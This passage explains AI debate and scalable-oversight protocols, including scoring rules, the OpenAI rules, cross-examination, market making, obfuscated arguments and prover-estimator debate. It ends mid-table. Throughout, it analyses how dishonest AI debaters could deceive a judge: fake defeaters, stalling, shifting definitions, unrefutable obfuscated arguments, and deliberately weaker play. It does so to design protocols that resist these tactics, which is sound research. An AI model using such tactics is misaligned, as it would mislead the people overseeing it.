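With c = 0.5 and three earlier statements from each debater, the threshold is 9%, so a single fake with a 10% chance of winning becomes worth trying. To hold the threshold at 20%, each new fee would have to be half of what the loser already owes. The fees would then grow by 50% per exchange, which is another form of rising stakes.

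Economists study similar decisions as wars of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides and lasts until one gives up. *A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017) applies the idea to two jurors who each have private evidence about a defendant, one leaning towards conviction and the other towards acquittal. They take turns proposing a verdict until two proposals in a row agree, and each round of delay lowers both jurors' payoffs. Jurors with stronger evidence for their side hold out longer, so a concession reveals something about the evidence.

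What a concession reveals depends on how far the jurors' aims differ. If they are not too biased, or if delay hurts them a lot, a juror concedes because the other's persistence has convinced it. If they are more biased or more patient, a juror may give up while still thinking the verdict wrong. Zero-sum debaters have completely opposed aims, so they are closer to the second case. A developer who penalizes them for speaking should treat a concession as the debater's forecast of the judge's verdict, not as an admission that the other side is right.

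In that harder kind of dispute, one juror's stubbornness makes the other give in sooner. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues find that if the juror who favours conviction becomes more biased, there are fewer wrongful acquittals but more wrongful convictions. A debater known to have a large supply of fakes could similarly make an honest opponent concede early. Their jurors also sometimes argue for a verdict they would not choose alone, because holding out lets them concede later. A fixed concession discount likewise tempts debaters to argue for an answer they would not choose alone, since they can still concede later.

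In the jury model, unlike under the debate rules, both jurors would rather convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and neither gains what the other loses through delay. Those losses therefore don't cancel the way ordinary speaking fees do. In a debate with one fake left, a fee above 0.2 that went to nobody would deter the lie, while the honest opponent would still gain by refuting it. But the game would no longer be zero-sum, because every statement would reduce the debaters' combined reward. Two copies of a model would maximize that reward by saying nothing.

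*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with human debaters in which the judge, but not the debaters, lost points for longer debates. Two people who had read a short story argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who had not read it. The judge could end the debate after any round. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. With this penalty, another round improves the score if it raises that probability from 90% to a little over 93%.

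Michael and colleagues did not penalize debaters for long debates because a debater that expected to lose might deliberately argue worse to end the debate sooner. This is a serious objection to a length penalty if debaters cannot concede, but a weaker one if they can, since conceding ends the penalty without a bad argument. Penalizing the judge for length also leaves a losing debater with a reason to keep lying for as long as the judge will listen.

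### What the rules need from the judge

A concession discount and a refundable fee need only one verdict from the judge, at the end. The protocol also needs an explicit way to concede, so the judge doesn't have to guess whether a weak reply was meant as one. If the fee is charged per statement, a debater will put as many fake claims as it can into each one. The rules would have to limit the length of a statement or charge for each claim, and someone would have to decide where one claim ends and the next begins.

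Rising stakes work only if the judge rules after every statement and is at least as reliable late in the debate as early on. This may be hard, because debates often become more technical as they go on. Suppose k = 2 and opponents refute 90% of fakes in the early turns but only 50% later, when the refutations are harder for the judge to follow. A lie worth 1 point at the start loses 0.62 points on average, while a lie worth 16 points later gains 1.6. The liar should then argue honestly, or concede small exchanges, until the debate reaches a subject the judge understands poorly. The prover-estimator protocol reduces this danger by giving the human judge the final question only after the debaters have broken the claim down into something small enough to check.

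## Can turn order and debate structure remove the last-word advantage?

Scoring rules are meant to remove the incentive to lie in the last turn. Developers can also change who speaks last, how long a debate can run, and how far a judge should believe a claim nobody had time to answer. Demski examined how judges should treat such claims in 2020, some months before he wrote *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

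### What is an unanswered claim worth?

Demski's test case was a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and must rule on the sum of a long list. He considered three ways of judging.

If the judge backed whichever side seemed more likely to be right, debaters would gain little by exposing lies. Catching a debater in a lie about half the list is weak evidence about the true total, especially early in training, when both sides are often wrong. Later in training, a judge who knows that the first speaker usually picks the true answer would give little weight to whether that speaker could defend it.

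Under another rule, suggested by school debating, the judge accepts any claim that nobody has answered and rejects any refuted claim unless the refutation was itself refuted. Demski called this a terrible rule because it rewards whoever gets the last word. If the debate about the $100 bill ended with the claim that Sally is allergic to cats, the judge would have to accept that claim.

Demski's third rule was that a debater loses by being the first to say something that the judge, with the opponent's help, can recognise as false. He liked this at first, then saw that it discourages detail. Suppose one debater says only that the sum is 92, while the other says that it is 91 and that the two halves add up to 50 and 41. The more helpful debater has given its opponent extra figures to attack. The opponent can call them false and refuse to elaborate, and the judge, who can't add up either half,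 has no grounds for ruling against the opponent.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *AI safety via debate*, replied that the credit for an unanswered claim should depend on how much of the debate is left. If nobody challenges a claim with ten rounds remaining, the judge may assume that it would survive a nine-round debate. When no rounds remain, the lack of a challenge is no evidence for the claim, and the judge has to go by how plausible it is without support. A judge following this rule would treat a last-minute claim that Sally has an allergy as roughly as likely as an allergy in anyone else. The last speaker can still gain by lying, but only with a lie that the judge would find plausible without support. A debater who justifies its answer would also beat one who neither justifies its own answer nor challenges the other's.

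Christiano granted that the assumption about unchallenged claims is false early in training. Even later, silence means only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He said that how much a judge should infer from silence is an open research question.

Another commenter defended the rule that judges should give their honest opinion, at least for yes-or-no questions where the developers assign each debater a side. With assigned sides, the judge has no reason to trust the first speaker more than the second. Demski agreed that this removed much of his worry. But one side always has to argue for a falsehood, so the outcome depends on whether the other side can expose it in time.

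### The OpenAI rules

A team at OpenAI tried to build protection against stalling into the debate. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from late 2019 in which people played the debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, confusing physics problems. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

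One exchange concerned whether the water level changes when a floating iceberg melts. The honest debater asked whether the level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. Not wanting to answer, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "the density varying" meant, and added a new question. Barnes and colleagues interpret this as playing for time. The reply contained no false argument for the honest debater to refute, but it used up a turn and drew attention away from the weak point.

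The team's later rules divide a debate into rounds. In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time. Each has 250 characters, including the claim or objection under dispute.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They may attack particular claims or the way the claims fit together, and each has another 250 characters.
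3. For each objection it faces, a debater either concedes, which adds the objection to its argument, or challenges it.
4. The next round is about one of the challenged objections. The depth limit, which is the number of further rounds allowed, falls by one.
5. When the limit reaches zero, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it. Whoever wins this final round wins the whole debate.

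When both debaters write at the same time, neither has the advantage of replying last within a round, and both have to argue for their own answer. The team had noticed that dishonest debaters did well when they were the first to break the problem down. They could do this in a misleading way and fill in the parts with true statements, which left the honest debater able to do little but criticize their argument.

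Debaters can still have an unanswered last word. If a round reaches the depth limit, each debater submits objections that the other cannot challenge. Speaking order gives neither an advantage, but a fake defeater among these objections goes unrefuted.

Requiring debaters to either concede or challenge a point blocks the iceberg tactic. The honest debater could object, for example, that the level stays the same regardless of how the density varies. The opponent would then have to accept this objection or defend its position in a new round. It could not reply with a question, and any new objection would be a separate item.

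Moving to a single objection stops a debater from reopening points it has lost, because the next round concerns only the selected dispute. The depth limit caps the debate's length, so a limit of five allows at most six rounds. Because the judge rules on the final, narrow claim, a debater gains little from having said a lot earlier. But if the judge gets that claim wrong, that one error decides the whole debate.

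None of these rules gives a losing debater a reason to stop. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better chance than that. An honest debater should challenge the objection only if doing so gives it a better chance than conceding. If it would win 85% of the time by debating a particular false objection but 88% by letting the objection stand, it should concede. The judge will therefore sometimes see an honest debater accept a falsehood, but the rules tell the judge to treat conceded objections as probably valid. The team was fairly sure that this instruction was wrong but had no replacement.

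The judge also has to assume that one of the debaters never lies or misleads, so a debater caught in a clear lie should lose. Barnes and colleagues argue that optimal play is the same even if this assumption is false. As long as the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, whatever happens when both lie. A false assumption could still matter in training, because a debater that becomes somewhat less dishonest may get no reward for it. One commenter thought that the more blatant liar would usually get caught first, which would give some reward for improvement, but also expected a debater cornered on a point to argue that the point was irrelevant.

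Christiano mentioned a revision in which the debaters return to the original dispute after settling a narrower one. A debater that had made an untenable claim would then eventually be penalized for it, on top of the result of the narrower dispute. This comes closer to deterring such claims, though the strength of the deterrent would depend on the size of the penalty, as under Demski's scoring rule.

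### Who chooses the branch?

When several challenged objections are available at once, someone has to choose which to pursue. Barnes and colleagues did not settle how to make this choice, and as a precaution they let the dishonest debater make it. In principle this does no harm, because an honest debater that objects only to false claims and challenges only false objections is on the right side of every dispute.

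The dishonest debater can pick whichever dispute takes longest to resolve. Demski noticed that it could always choose a dispute within its own argument, which might be endless, and so keep the debate away from the honest debater's finite argument tree.

Letting each side choose half the time solves this only if the debate has enough extra rounds. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a dishonest debater that repeats the same question whenever it gets to choose. Suppose the honest debater needs to choose four times to reach a claim that the judge can check, and its opponent wastes every round it controls. If a coin toss decides who chooses in each round, the debate reaches a checkable claim within eight rounds 64% of the time and within sixteen rounds 99% of the time.

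Barnes and Christiano responded with "recursion payments". After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater chooses, and if both would, one of them is picked at random to choose.

Requiring a payment to continue discourages pointless looping much better than it discourages a losing debater from prolonging the debate. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a payment of 0.02 is worthwhile for a losing debater with just a 1% chance of turning the debate around. Deterring a debater with a 10% chance would take a payment above 0.2, and an honest debater might then be unwilling to pay for the several rounds it needs. The debate stays zero-sum only if the payment goes to the opponent.

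Choosing a branch is also difficult when every claim in an argument is true but the claims together suggest something false, because the honest debater has no false claim to pursue. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to each round about which answer is better given everything said in that round. The honest debater can choose that question and argue that the claims are misleading when taken together.

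### Arguments that never reach the ground

A depth limit ends the debate, but it doesn't ensure that the debate has reached anything the judge can check. Demski worried about circular arguments too long for the debate to complete the circle, endless chains of reasons (such as his "2+2 is 5" argument), and finite trees with an error far below the limit. He wrote that the case for the OpenAI rules showed only that no rival could beat the winning answer in a debate of a given depth. A dishonest answer could pass that test at every depth.

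As mentioned earlier, Barnes replied that an answer with a short enough tree will beat any answer without one. Christiano's advice to judges explains why. When no rounds remain, a judge should reject "X because Y and Z" unless Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident. A circular or endless argument leaves the judge unsure of its final claims, and therefore of every claim that rests on them, including the answer. A debater avoids this problem if their tree ends in claims the judge can check.

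Barnes's reply works for the arithmetic example, but it requires the honest debater to have a short enough argument at every point to which its opponent can steer the debate, not just a short tree for the original answer. Suppose the dishonest debater keeps choosing the branch and leads the debate down its own chain to the claim that 2+50 is 53. The honest debater's tree for 2+2 no longer helps, but the honest debater still wins because it can show in one step that 2+50 is 52. In a subject less clear-cut than arithmetic, the dishonest debater could steer toward a false claim that takes many steps to disprove and reach it just before the limit.

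Demski would have preferred debates to end at random, so that a debater could never count on making a final statement the opponent couldn't answer. The OpenAI rules use a known limit and rely on the judge to discount claims made at that point. The limit does less damage if the judge is willing to say "I don't know, but I suspect X" than if the judge has to treat the last claim as established.

Barnes acknowledged that debaters may know things but have no argument for them that people can understand and that ends within the limit. The rules give debaters no reason to be honest about those things.

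### Questioning an earlier copy

Making debaters commit to specific claims revealed that they could also evade refutation by changing what their words meant. Barnes and colleagues give the example of an iceberg with a large air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater uses whichever meaning defends the step under attack, and the honest debater doesn't have enough space to explain the trick.

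Cross-examination prevents this by saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters and quote the answer to the judge. The copy doesn't know what happened after the statement, so it can't adapt its definition to the current attack. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time unless someone quotes an answer.

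Suppose the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy consistently says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy consistently includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases, since the air escapes and doesn't sink. If the answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge two conflicting answers. The rules allow about ten attempts at a question, and a copy that picked between the two meanings at random would have a 1 in 512 chance of giving the same answer all ten times.

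A debater can still try to answer vaguely. Barnes and colleagues hope this will backfire, because a debater that won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later. They admit some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the mechanism.

In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said saved copies were one of the changes that made debate feel much more promising to her. Human debaters have no such copies, so the team devised substitutes, which created new ways to stall. Under one substitute, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return the debate to the earlier round, have the opponent commit to a definition, and replay from there. A debater who expects to lose could do this repeatedly to keep the debate from advancing, so the method relies on good faith.

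The other substitute uses teams of two. A debater who suspects an opponent of changing a definition can issue a challenge. The opponent's partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, then answers the same question as the opponent. The challenger's partner guesses who gave which answer, and the challenger's team wins the debate if the guess is right. A commenter noticed that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge immediately. A losing team could, for example, raise its chance from 10% to 50%. The researchers had not tested this version.

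#### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends what debate can in theory settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. Researchers believe NEXP is much larger than PSPACE.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a very long computation, and even a single state of the computer's memory is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater gives a false result and a vague description of the state at the halfway point. In an ordinary debate, the honest debater wants to challenge whichever half contains the error. But after a couple of rounds, the descriptions at the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many exact states may fit each description, and the honest debater can't tell which half to challenge.

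With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start, about any single bit of any state of the computation. If the copy's usual answers are fixed, they form a complete record of the computation, and the honest debater can repeatedly halve the disputed stretch until one false step remains. That step involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the dishonest debater now gives different values for those bits, the honest debater quotes the copy's answers to expose the contradiction.

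The argument assumes that each debater has all the information the other has, because they are copies of one model. A commenter objected that the two copies might think about different things, since each works on its own case. Someone replied that both debaters could run on top of a single network and share its intermediate computations. The argument also requires debaters with unlimited computing power, as the PSPACE result does.

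Cross-examination may also leave the game without an equilibrium. A dishonest debater does best when its opponent can't predict its answers but its own earlier copies give the same ones. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose if they choose different moves. If teammates settle on a move, their opponents can predict and beat it. If they each choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues think the formal version of cross-examination has no equilibria, in which case training isn't guaranteed to converge, even if each lie is easy to expose.

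### Market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the two debaters with a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows.

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the judge will say yes once the judge has heard all the arguments.
2. The adversary adds an argument chosen to move that estimate as far as possible in either direction.
3. The predictor makes a new estimate, and the adversary earns a reward equal to the size of the change.
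4. These steps repeat until the estimate stops changing. The judge then answers, and the predictor earns more the closer its estimates were to that answer.

After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary. Hubinger compares the predictor's estimate to a price in a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome. A trader who could influence the outcome would profit most by moving it far from the current price, so a stable price suggests that no such move remains.

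The adversary has no side to defend, so it can't lose the way a debater can. Suppose the predictor estimates a 70% chance that the judge will finally choose the kitten, and the adversary falsely claims that Sally is allergic to cats. If the predictor expects a later argument to reveal that Sally has kept cats for years, its estimate stays at 70% and the adversary gains nothing from the lie. Speaking last gives no advantage in itself, because the process normally ends only when no further argument would change the estimate.

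A less skilled predictor can be fooled, which gives an adversary that plans ahead a reason to prolong the process. Suppose honest arguments would move the estimate from 50% to 90%, earning the adversary a reward of 0.4. It could instead tell a lie that moves the estimate down to 10%, then expose the lie and move the estimate up to 90%, earning 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. *AI safety via market making* therefore requires the adversary to be myopic, as Demski wanted his debaters to be. Hubinger thinks developers could verify this more easily than the myopia that debate requires. A debater must ignore other debates but may plan within its own, whereas the adversary must not plan across steps.

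Hubinger also adds cross-examination. Each argument comes with a copy of the adversary that made it, and the adversary can use the copy's answers in a later argument to expose a lie. Exposing the lie would reverse the change it caused in the estimate and earn the adversary a large reward, so the predictor should learn to ignore such lies from the start.

Hubinger accepts that an estimate can settle on the wrong answer if the judge finds false arguments more convincing than true ones. If convincing replies never run out, the estimate may not settle at all. The developers would then have to limit the number of arguments, and the outcome could again depend on which argument came last.

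A commenter raised a separate objection about efficiency. A debate can settle the sum of 1,024 numbers in about ten steps, because the judge can trust unchallenged claims about halves of the list. In market making, the judge has to reach the right total from the arguments alone, which takes about a thousand steps. This would limit market making to problems in NP. Hubinger answered that the predictor could learn the sums of small sets first, and that the judge could then consult it about the halves of larger ones. He thought this might extend the method to any problem a computer can solve. But the judge would then be relying on the predictor, so errors about small sets could spread to large ones.

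*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes market making among language models as a possible alternative to a contest of persuasion. The models act as traders and update a shared probability as they present evidence. But if the final price depends on what the traders or the judge believe, persuasion still matters, because a false argument that nobody corrects is as profitable as a true one.

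### Letting the judge end the debate

In the human experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge could end a debate after any round. This lets the judge cut off padding, but debaters can still influence when the debate ends, because people tend to stop when they feel sure and a good fake defeater makes them feel sure. Suppose a debater has one fake left and wins only if the debate ends right after it. If debates end at random, with a 10% chance after each turn, the debater wins 10% of the time. That rises to 50% if hearing the fake leads the judge to stop half the time.

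Requiring the judge to offer the losing side a reply before stopping would prevent this, but a debater with an endless supply of fakes could then keep the debate going forever. Having both sides write a closing statement at the same time avoids that, but nobody can answer either statement, as in the final round of the OpenAI rules.

Penalising the judge for delay, as Michael and colleagues did, can reward stalling. Under their penalty, a judge who gives the correct answer a 60% chance should ask for another round only if it is likely to raise that probability above about 62%. A debater who makes the next round uninformative, as the iceberg debater did with a counter-question, can make it rational for the judge to end the debate.

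The judge could use a stricter test than confidence. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes research on debates between AI systems with a human moderator, in the hope that every answer people rely on will rest on something a human fully understood. A judge with that aim would keep asking questions until they could explain the answer themselves. This would make it harder to win with an unsupported final claim, though people can also misjudge how well they understand something.

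| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Less credit for silence as time runs out | Winning by default with an unanswered claim | Final lies that sound plausible unaided |
| Simultaneous turns | Gains from speaking first or last | Unanswered objections from both sides in the final round |
| Concede or challenge each objection | Dodging and counter-questions | Tactical concessions and vague wording |
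| One disputed objection per round | Reopening lost points | Steering towards the slowest dispute |
| Depth limit | Endless debates | True answers that need deeper trees |
| Payment to choose the branch | Hopeless looping | Prolongation with a real chance of success |
| Cross-examination | Shifting definitions | Evasive answers and a possible lack of equilibrium |
| Market making | A fixed last speaker, and rewards for lies the predictor sees through | Estimates that settle on a falsehood, and adversaries that plan ahead |
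| Judge ends the debate | Padding that the judge recognises | Lies that make the judge stop too soon |

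## What if the dishonest debater makes an argument too large to check?

OpenAI researchers' structural rules work only if the honest debater can find the false claim once the dishonest debater has committed to it. Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that the honest debater often can't. In their physics debates, a dishonest debater could build what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a wrong answer that both debaters knew contained an error but neither could locate.

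Shah's tree proof is about a first debater who tells the truth, so it doesn't cover this case. When the first debater is lying, the second has to pick the false branch at every split, and it may not be able to do this even if it knows the answer is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example about prime numbers. A fast test can reveal that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If the number is the product of two large random primes, nobody knows a quick way to find them. A dishonest debater who claims the number is prime can split the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which.

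A judge might recognize that this particular argument is weak, since factors are known to be hard to find and failing to find one proves little. The OpenAI team found no similar sign of weakness in the physics arguments.

### One false step in a thousand

The team also described a general recipe. Suppose the liar falsely claims that the water level rises when an iceberg melts. The liar picks a technical claim about the ice, A, that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false. It then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, the water rises. Exactly one of these statements is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. When A is false, the second statement counts as true because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

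With slightly more careful wording, the dishonest debater can keep splitting each statement in two, so that a true statement becomes two true ones and a false statement becomes one true and one false. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false.

Suppose the honest debater chooses which half of the argument to dispute in each of ten rounds. If it has no idea where the error is, it picks the right half with probability 1/2 each time, so the debate reaches the false step with probability 1/1,024. Otherwise the judge checks a true step and the dishonest debater wins. A debater that picks the right half 60% of the time still reaches the error in only 0.6% of debates, and one that picks it 90% of the time reaches the error in 35%.

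More rounds don't help, because ten are already enough to isolate a single step. If the liar uses ten extra rounds to split the steps further, the chance of reaching the error falls to about one in a million. Repeating the whole debate helps, but slowly. With random choices, a 95% chance of finding the error requires about 3,100 debates, three times as much work for the judge as reading all 1,024 steps.

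The judge can't reject every long argument that the opponent claims has an error but can't locate, because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a true argument. In both cases, the judge checks a step and finds it correct. If the judge started out undecided, finding one correct step raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.02%. Buhl and colleagues describe the outcome as a forced draw, since neither debater can point to a flaw in the other's case.

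The scoring rules from earlier sections fail here too. An obfuscated argument is a fake defeater that the opponent refutes with probability r = 1/1,024. Under Demski's rule, with a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each turn, the penalty for a refuted argument would have to exceed 1,100 points to deter obfuscation. With a penalty that large, honest debaters would stay silent if there were even a small chance of a convincing fake reply.

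One commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the honest debater to have trouble making its case. For example, a physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have led to messy calculations before, but that experience is hard to turn into steps a judge can check.

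The team concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. This holds when the argument is small compared with the available computation, or so robust that it fails only if many steps are wrong. The later protocols each rely on one of these properties.

### Writing the whole argument out

If the argument is small enough, the honest debater can check all of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol based on this idea. The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation and the judge needs far less.

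1. One debater, the defender, writes out every step of its argument.
2. The other, the critic, names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step and at the earlier steps it depends on. The defender wins if the step is correct, and the critic wins if it isn't.

An honest critic works through the argument and stops at the first error, which takes about as much effort as producing the argument did. If the argument has 1,024 steps, the critic may have to check them all, but the judge checks only one. The side arguing for the truth can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Researchers hoped in 2018 that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, and this has been proved in this setting.

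Obfuscation fails because the dishonest debater has to write down the false step and can't hide it in a summary. To claim that a 600-digit number has no factors, for example, it would have to write out a trial division for each of more than 10^290 candidates.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2023 paper also covers judges whose answers vary at random. At each step that needs human judgment, the defender states the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then combine random numbers from both sides to draw an answer with that probability, so neither controls the result. The critic can end the debate by challenging a probability.

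The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the defender leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic challenges the estimate, the judge's side puts the question to human raters, and the defender wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

The guarantee is weaker for these judges. The honest side wins at least 60% of debates instead of all of them, although taking the majority result of 101 debates would raise this to about 98%. The final result also must not depend too strongly on small changes in people's answers. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the result must change by less than Kδ, for some number K. The number of answers the judge must collect after a challenge grows with K². With the constants in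 the published proof, it is about 20 million when K is 1. This number does not grow with the length of the argument, and a tighter proof might reduce it, but nobody could collect that many human answers for each challenge.

The main restriction is that the defender must be able to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. This is reasonable for a legal contract, because every passage needs checking anyway. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. But for a large program, the defender would have to explain how and why every piece of code works. Much of the appeal of the original game was that debaters could avoid this by examining only the disputed part.

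### Probabilities in place of a search for the flaw

The 2025 prover-estimator protocol keeps the branching debate, but the second debater, the estimator, only has to give probabilities for the prover's subclaims instead of finding the error. The prover then has to show that those probabilities are wrong. The protocol works as follows in a debate with d splits, where ρ is the growth factor for the rewards.

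1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw from that probability produces a yes or a no. If this matches the prover's answer, the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
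4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, determines what this implies for the claim. If the prover said "too low", it earns the result (1 or 0) minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by a weight for the round. "Too high" earns the opposite, and "about right" earns nothing.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2.
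6. After the last split, the prover again says whether the probability is too low, too high or about right. A person then judges the subclaim, and the verdict takes the place of the random draw.

The rewards are zero-sum. Their weight is 1/ρ^d in the first round and grows by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 for the human verdict.

Suppose a liar claims that a number is prime and divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges. One range contains a factor, but neither debater knows which. The judge can check any single range. The estimator knows from the fast test that the number is not prime, so it gives "prime" a probability of 0. It also says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely, so each subclaim ("no factor here") has a probability of 99%. These estimates are consistent with each other because, whichever range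 contains the factor, one subclaim is false and the number is not prime.

The liar now has to find a mistake in these probabilities. If it picks a range at random and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining one, for an average of zero. It could come out ahead on average only if it knew where the factor was. The honest side therefore no longer loses when nobody can find the flaw in the liar's argument.

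The prover would have earned the small initial reward by telling the truth. The next table compares this case with others that have one split and ρ = 4, which makes the initial reward 1/16. In the drug example, a majority of 99 studies decides whether the drug works, and 66 of them had positive results.

| Prover's claim | Estimator's response | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works (true) | Agrees | 0.06 |
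| The drug works (true) | Denies it and doubts all 66 studies equally | 0.26 |
| The number is prime (false) | Denies it and doubts all 100 ranges equally | 0 |
| The number is prime (true) | Denies it and doubts all 100 ranges equally | 0.01 |

In the second row, the estimator has to reverse the majority in every draw, so each draw must count at least 17 of the 66 favourable studies as wrong. It therefore gives each of the 66 a 26% chance of being wrong. The prover picks any one of them, says the estimate is too low and gains 0.26 when the judge confirms the study. The estimator loses more by denying the truth than it would by accepting it.

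In the last row, the estimator does better by denying the truth. It can deny the conclusion by casting only 1% doubt on each range, so the prover earns 0.01 for exposing the denial, less than the 0.06 it would earn if the estimator agreed.

### Stability and its cost

These two true claims differ in what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. The drug claim is stable with ρ just under 4. The claim about 100 ranges has ρ = 100, because if each range has a 1% chance of error, the errors can be arranged so that exactly one range is always wrong.

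The current definition dates from a July 2026 revision. The original preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the mistake and repaired the proof by using each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong instead.

The protocol needs stability only to reward true arguments. If an argument is unstable, a good estimator can defeat it whether its conclusion is true or false. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat instability as making the system less useful but not less safe, since it fails to give an answer but doesn't give a wrong one. The loss of usefulness could still be large, because a single bad step is enough to invalidate a mathematical proof, and the same is often true of computer code.

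A prover can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. For example, a programmer might supply many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them doesn't undermine the case for the code. The prover needs only one stable way to split a claim, and training would favour it over the unstable ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

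The estimator may also need much more computation than the prover. In the proof, the ratio between the two grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 1.2 billion for nine, and it has more than 90 digits for the 99 studies. Splits therefore have to be small, but small splits limit the redundancy that makes an argument stable. For example, a claim supported by six of nine studies has a ρ of only 3, but its split already has the factor of 1.2 billion.

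This is only an upper limit, and a trained model might give good estimates with far less computation. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it gives no practical way to find one and doesn't show that training will. It constructs the estimator with a procedure that repeatedly compares the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, which developers don't have.

### A guarantee about averages

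The 2025 theorem has two parts. If the prover can answer every subclaim and its splits are ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator. For every strategy the prover might adopt, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computation. A prover that answers more questions wrongly therefore earns less, provided that η is small enough.

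The average in the second part is taken over both the questions and the random draws, so the prover may gain from a wrong answer on one question as long as it loses on others. The proof builds the estimator by analysing a prover that is already fixed, so the equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an estimator close to the best reply.

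In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ρ = 4, five splits and ε = 1%, that is more than 95%. This holds only if the splits are stable, and the prover can answer the subclaims, on all but about 2.4 questions in a million. Training must also come within about 0.0000024 of the best achievable reward. The theorem does not limit how the remaining errors, up to 5%, are distributed, so they could all be about the same subject.

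### Sampling by sensitivity

Li and colleagues aim for a guarantee on each question. Their protocol drops the probabilities and has the critic choose subclaims at random, with weights that depend on how the argument fits together. The weights come from a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which mathematicians had already studied in work on checking untrusted proofs.

Suppose the defender has split a claim and given an answer to each subclaim. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that, if the defender's answers to all of them were wrong and the rest were right, the conclusion would change. Now give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total,

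t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q.

A standard method called linear programming finds this minimum and the weights that achieve it.

| Argument | Smallest sensitive blocks | Weights | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
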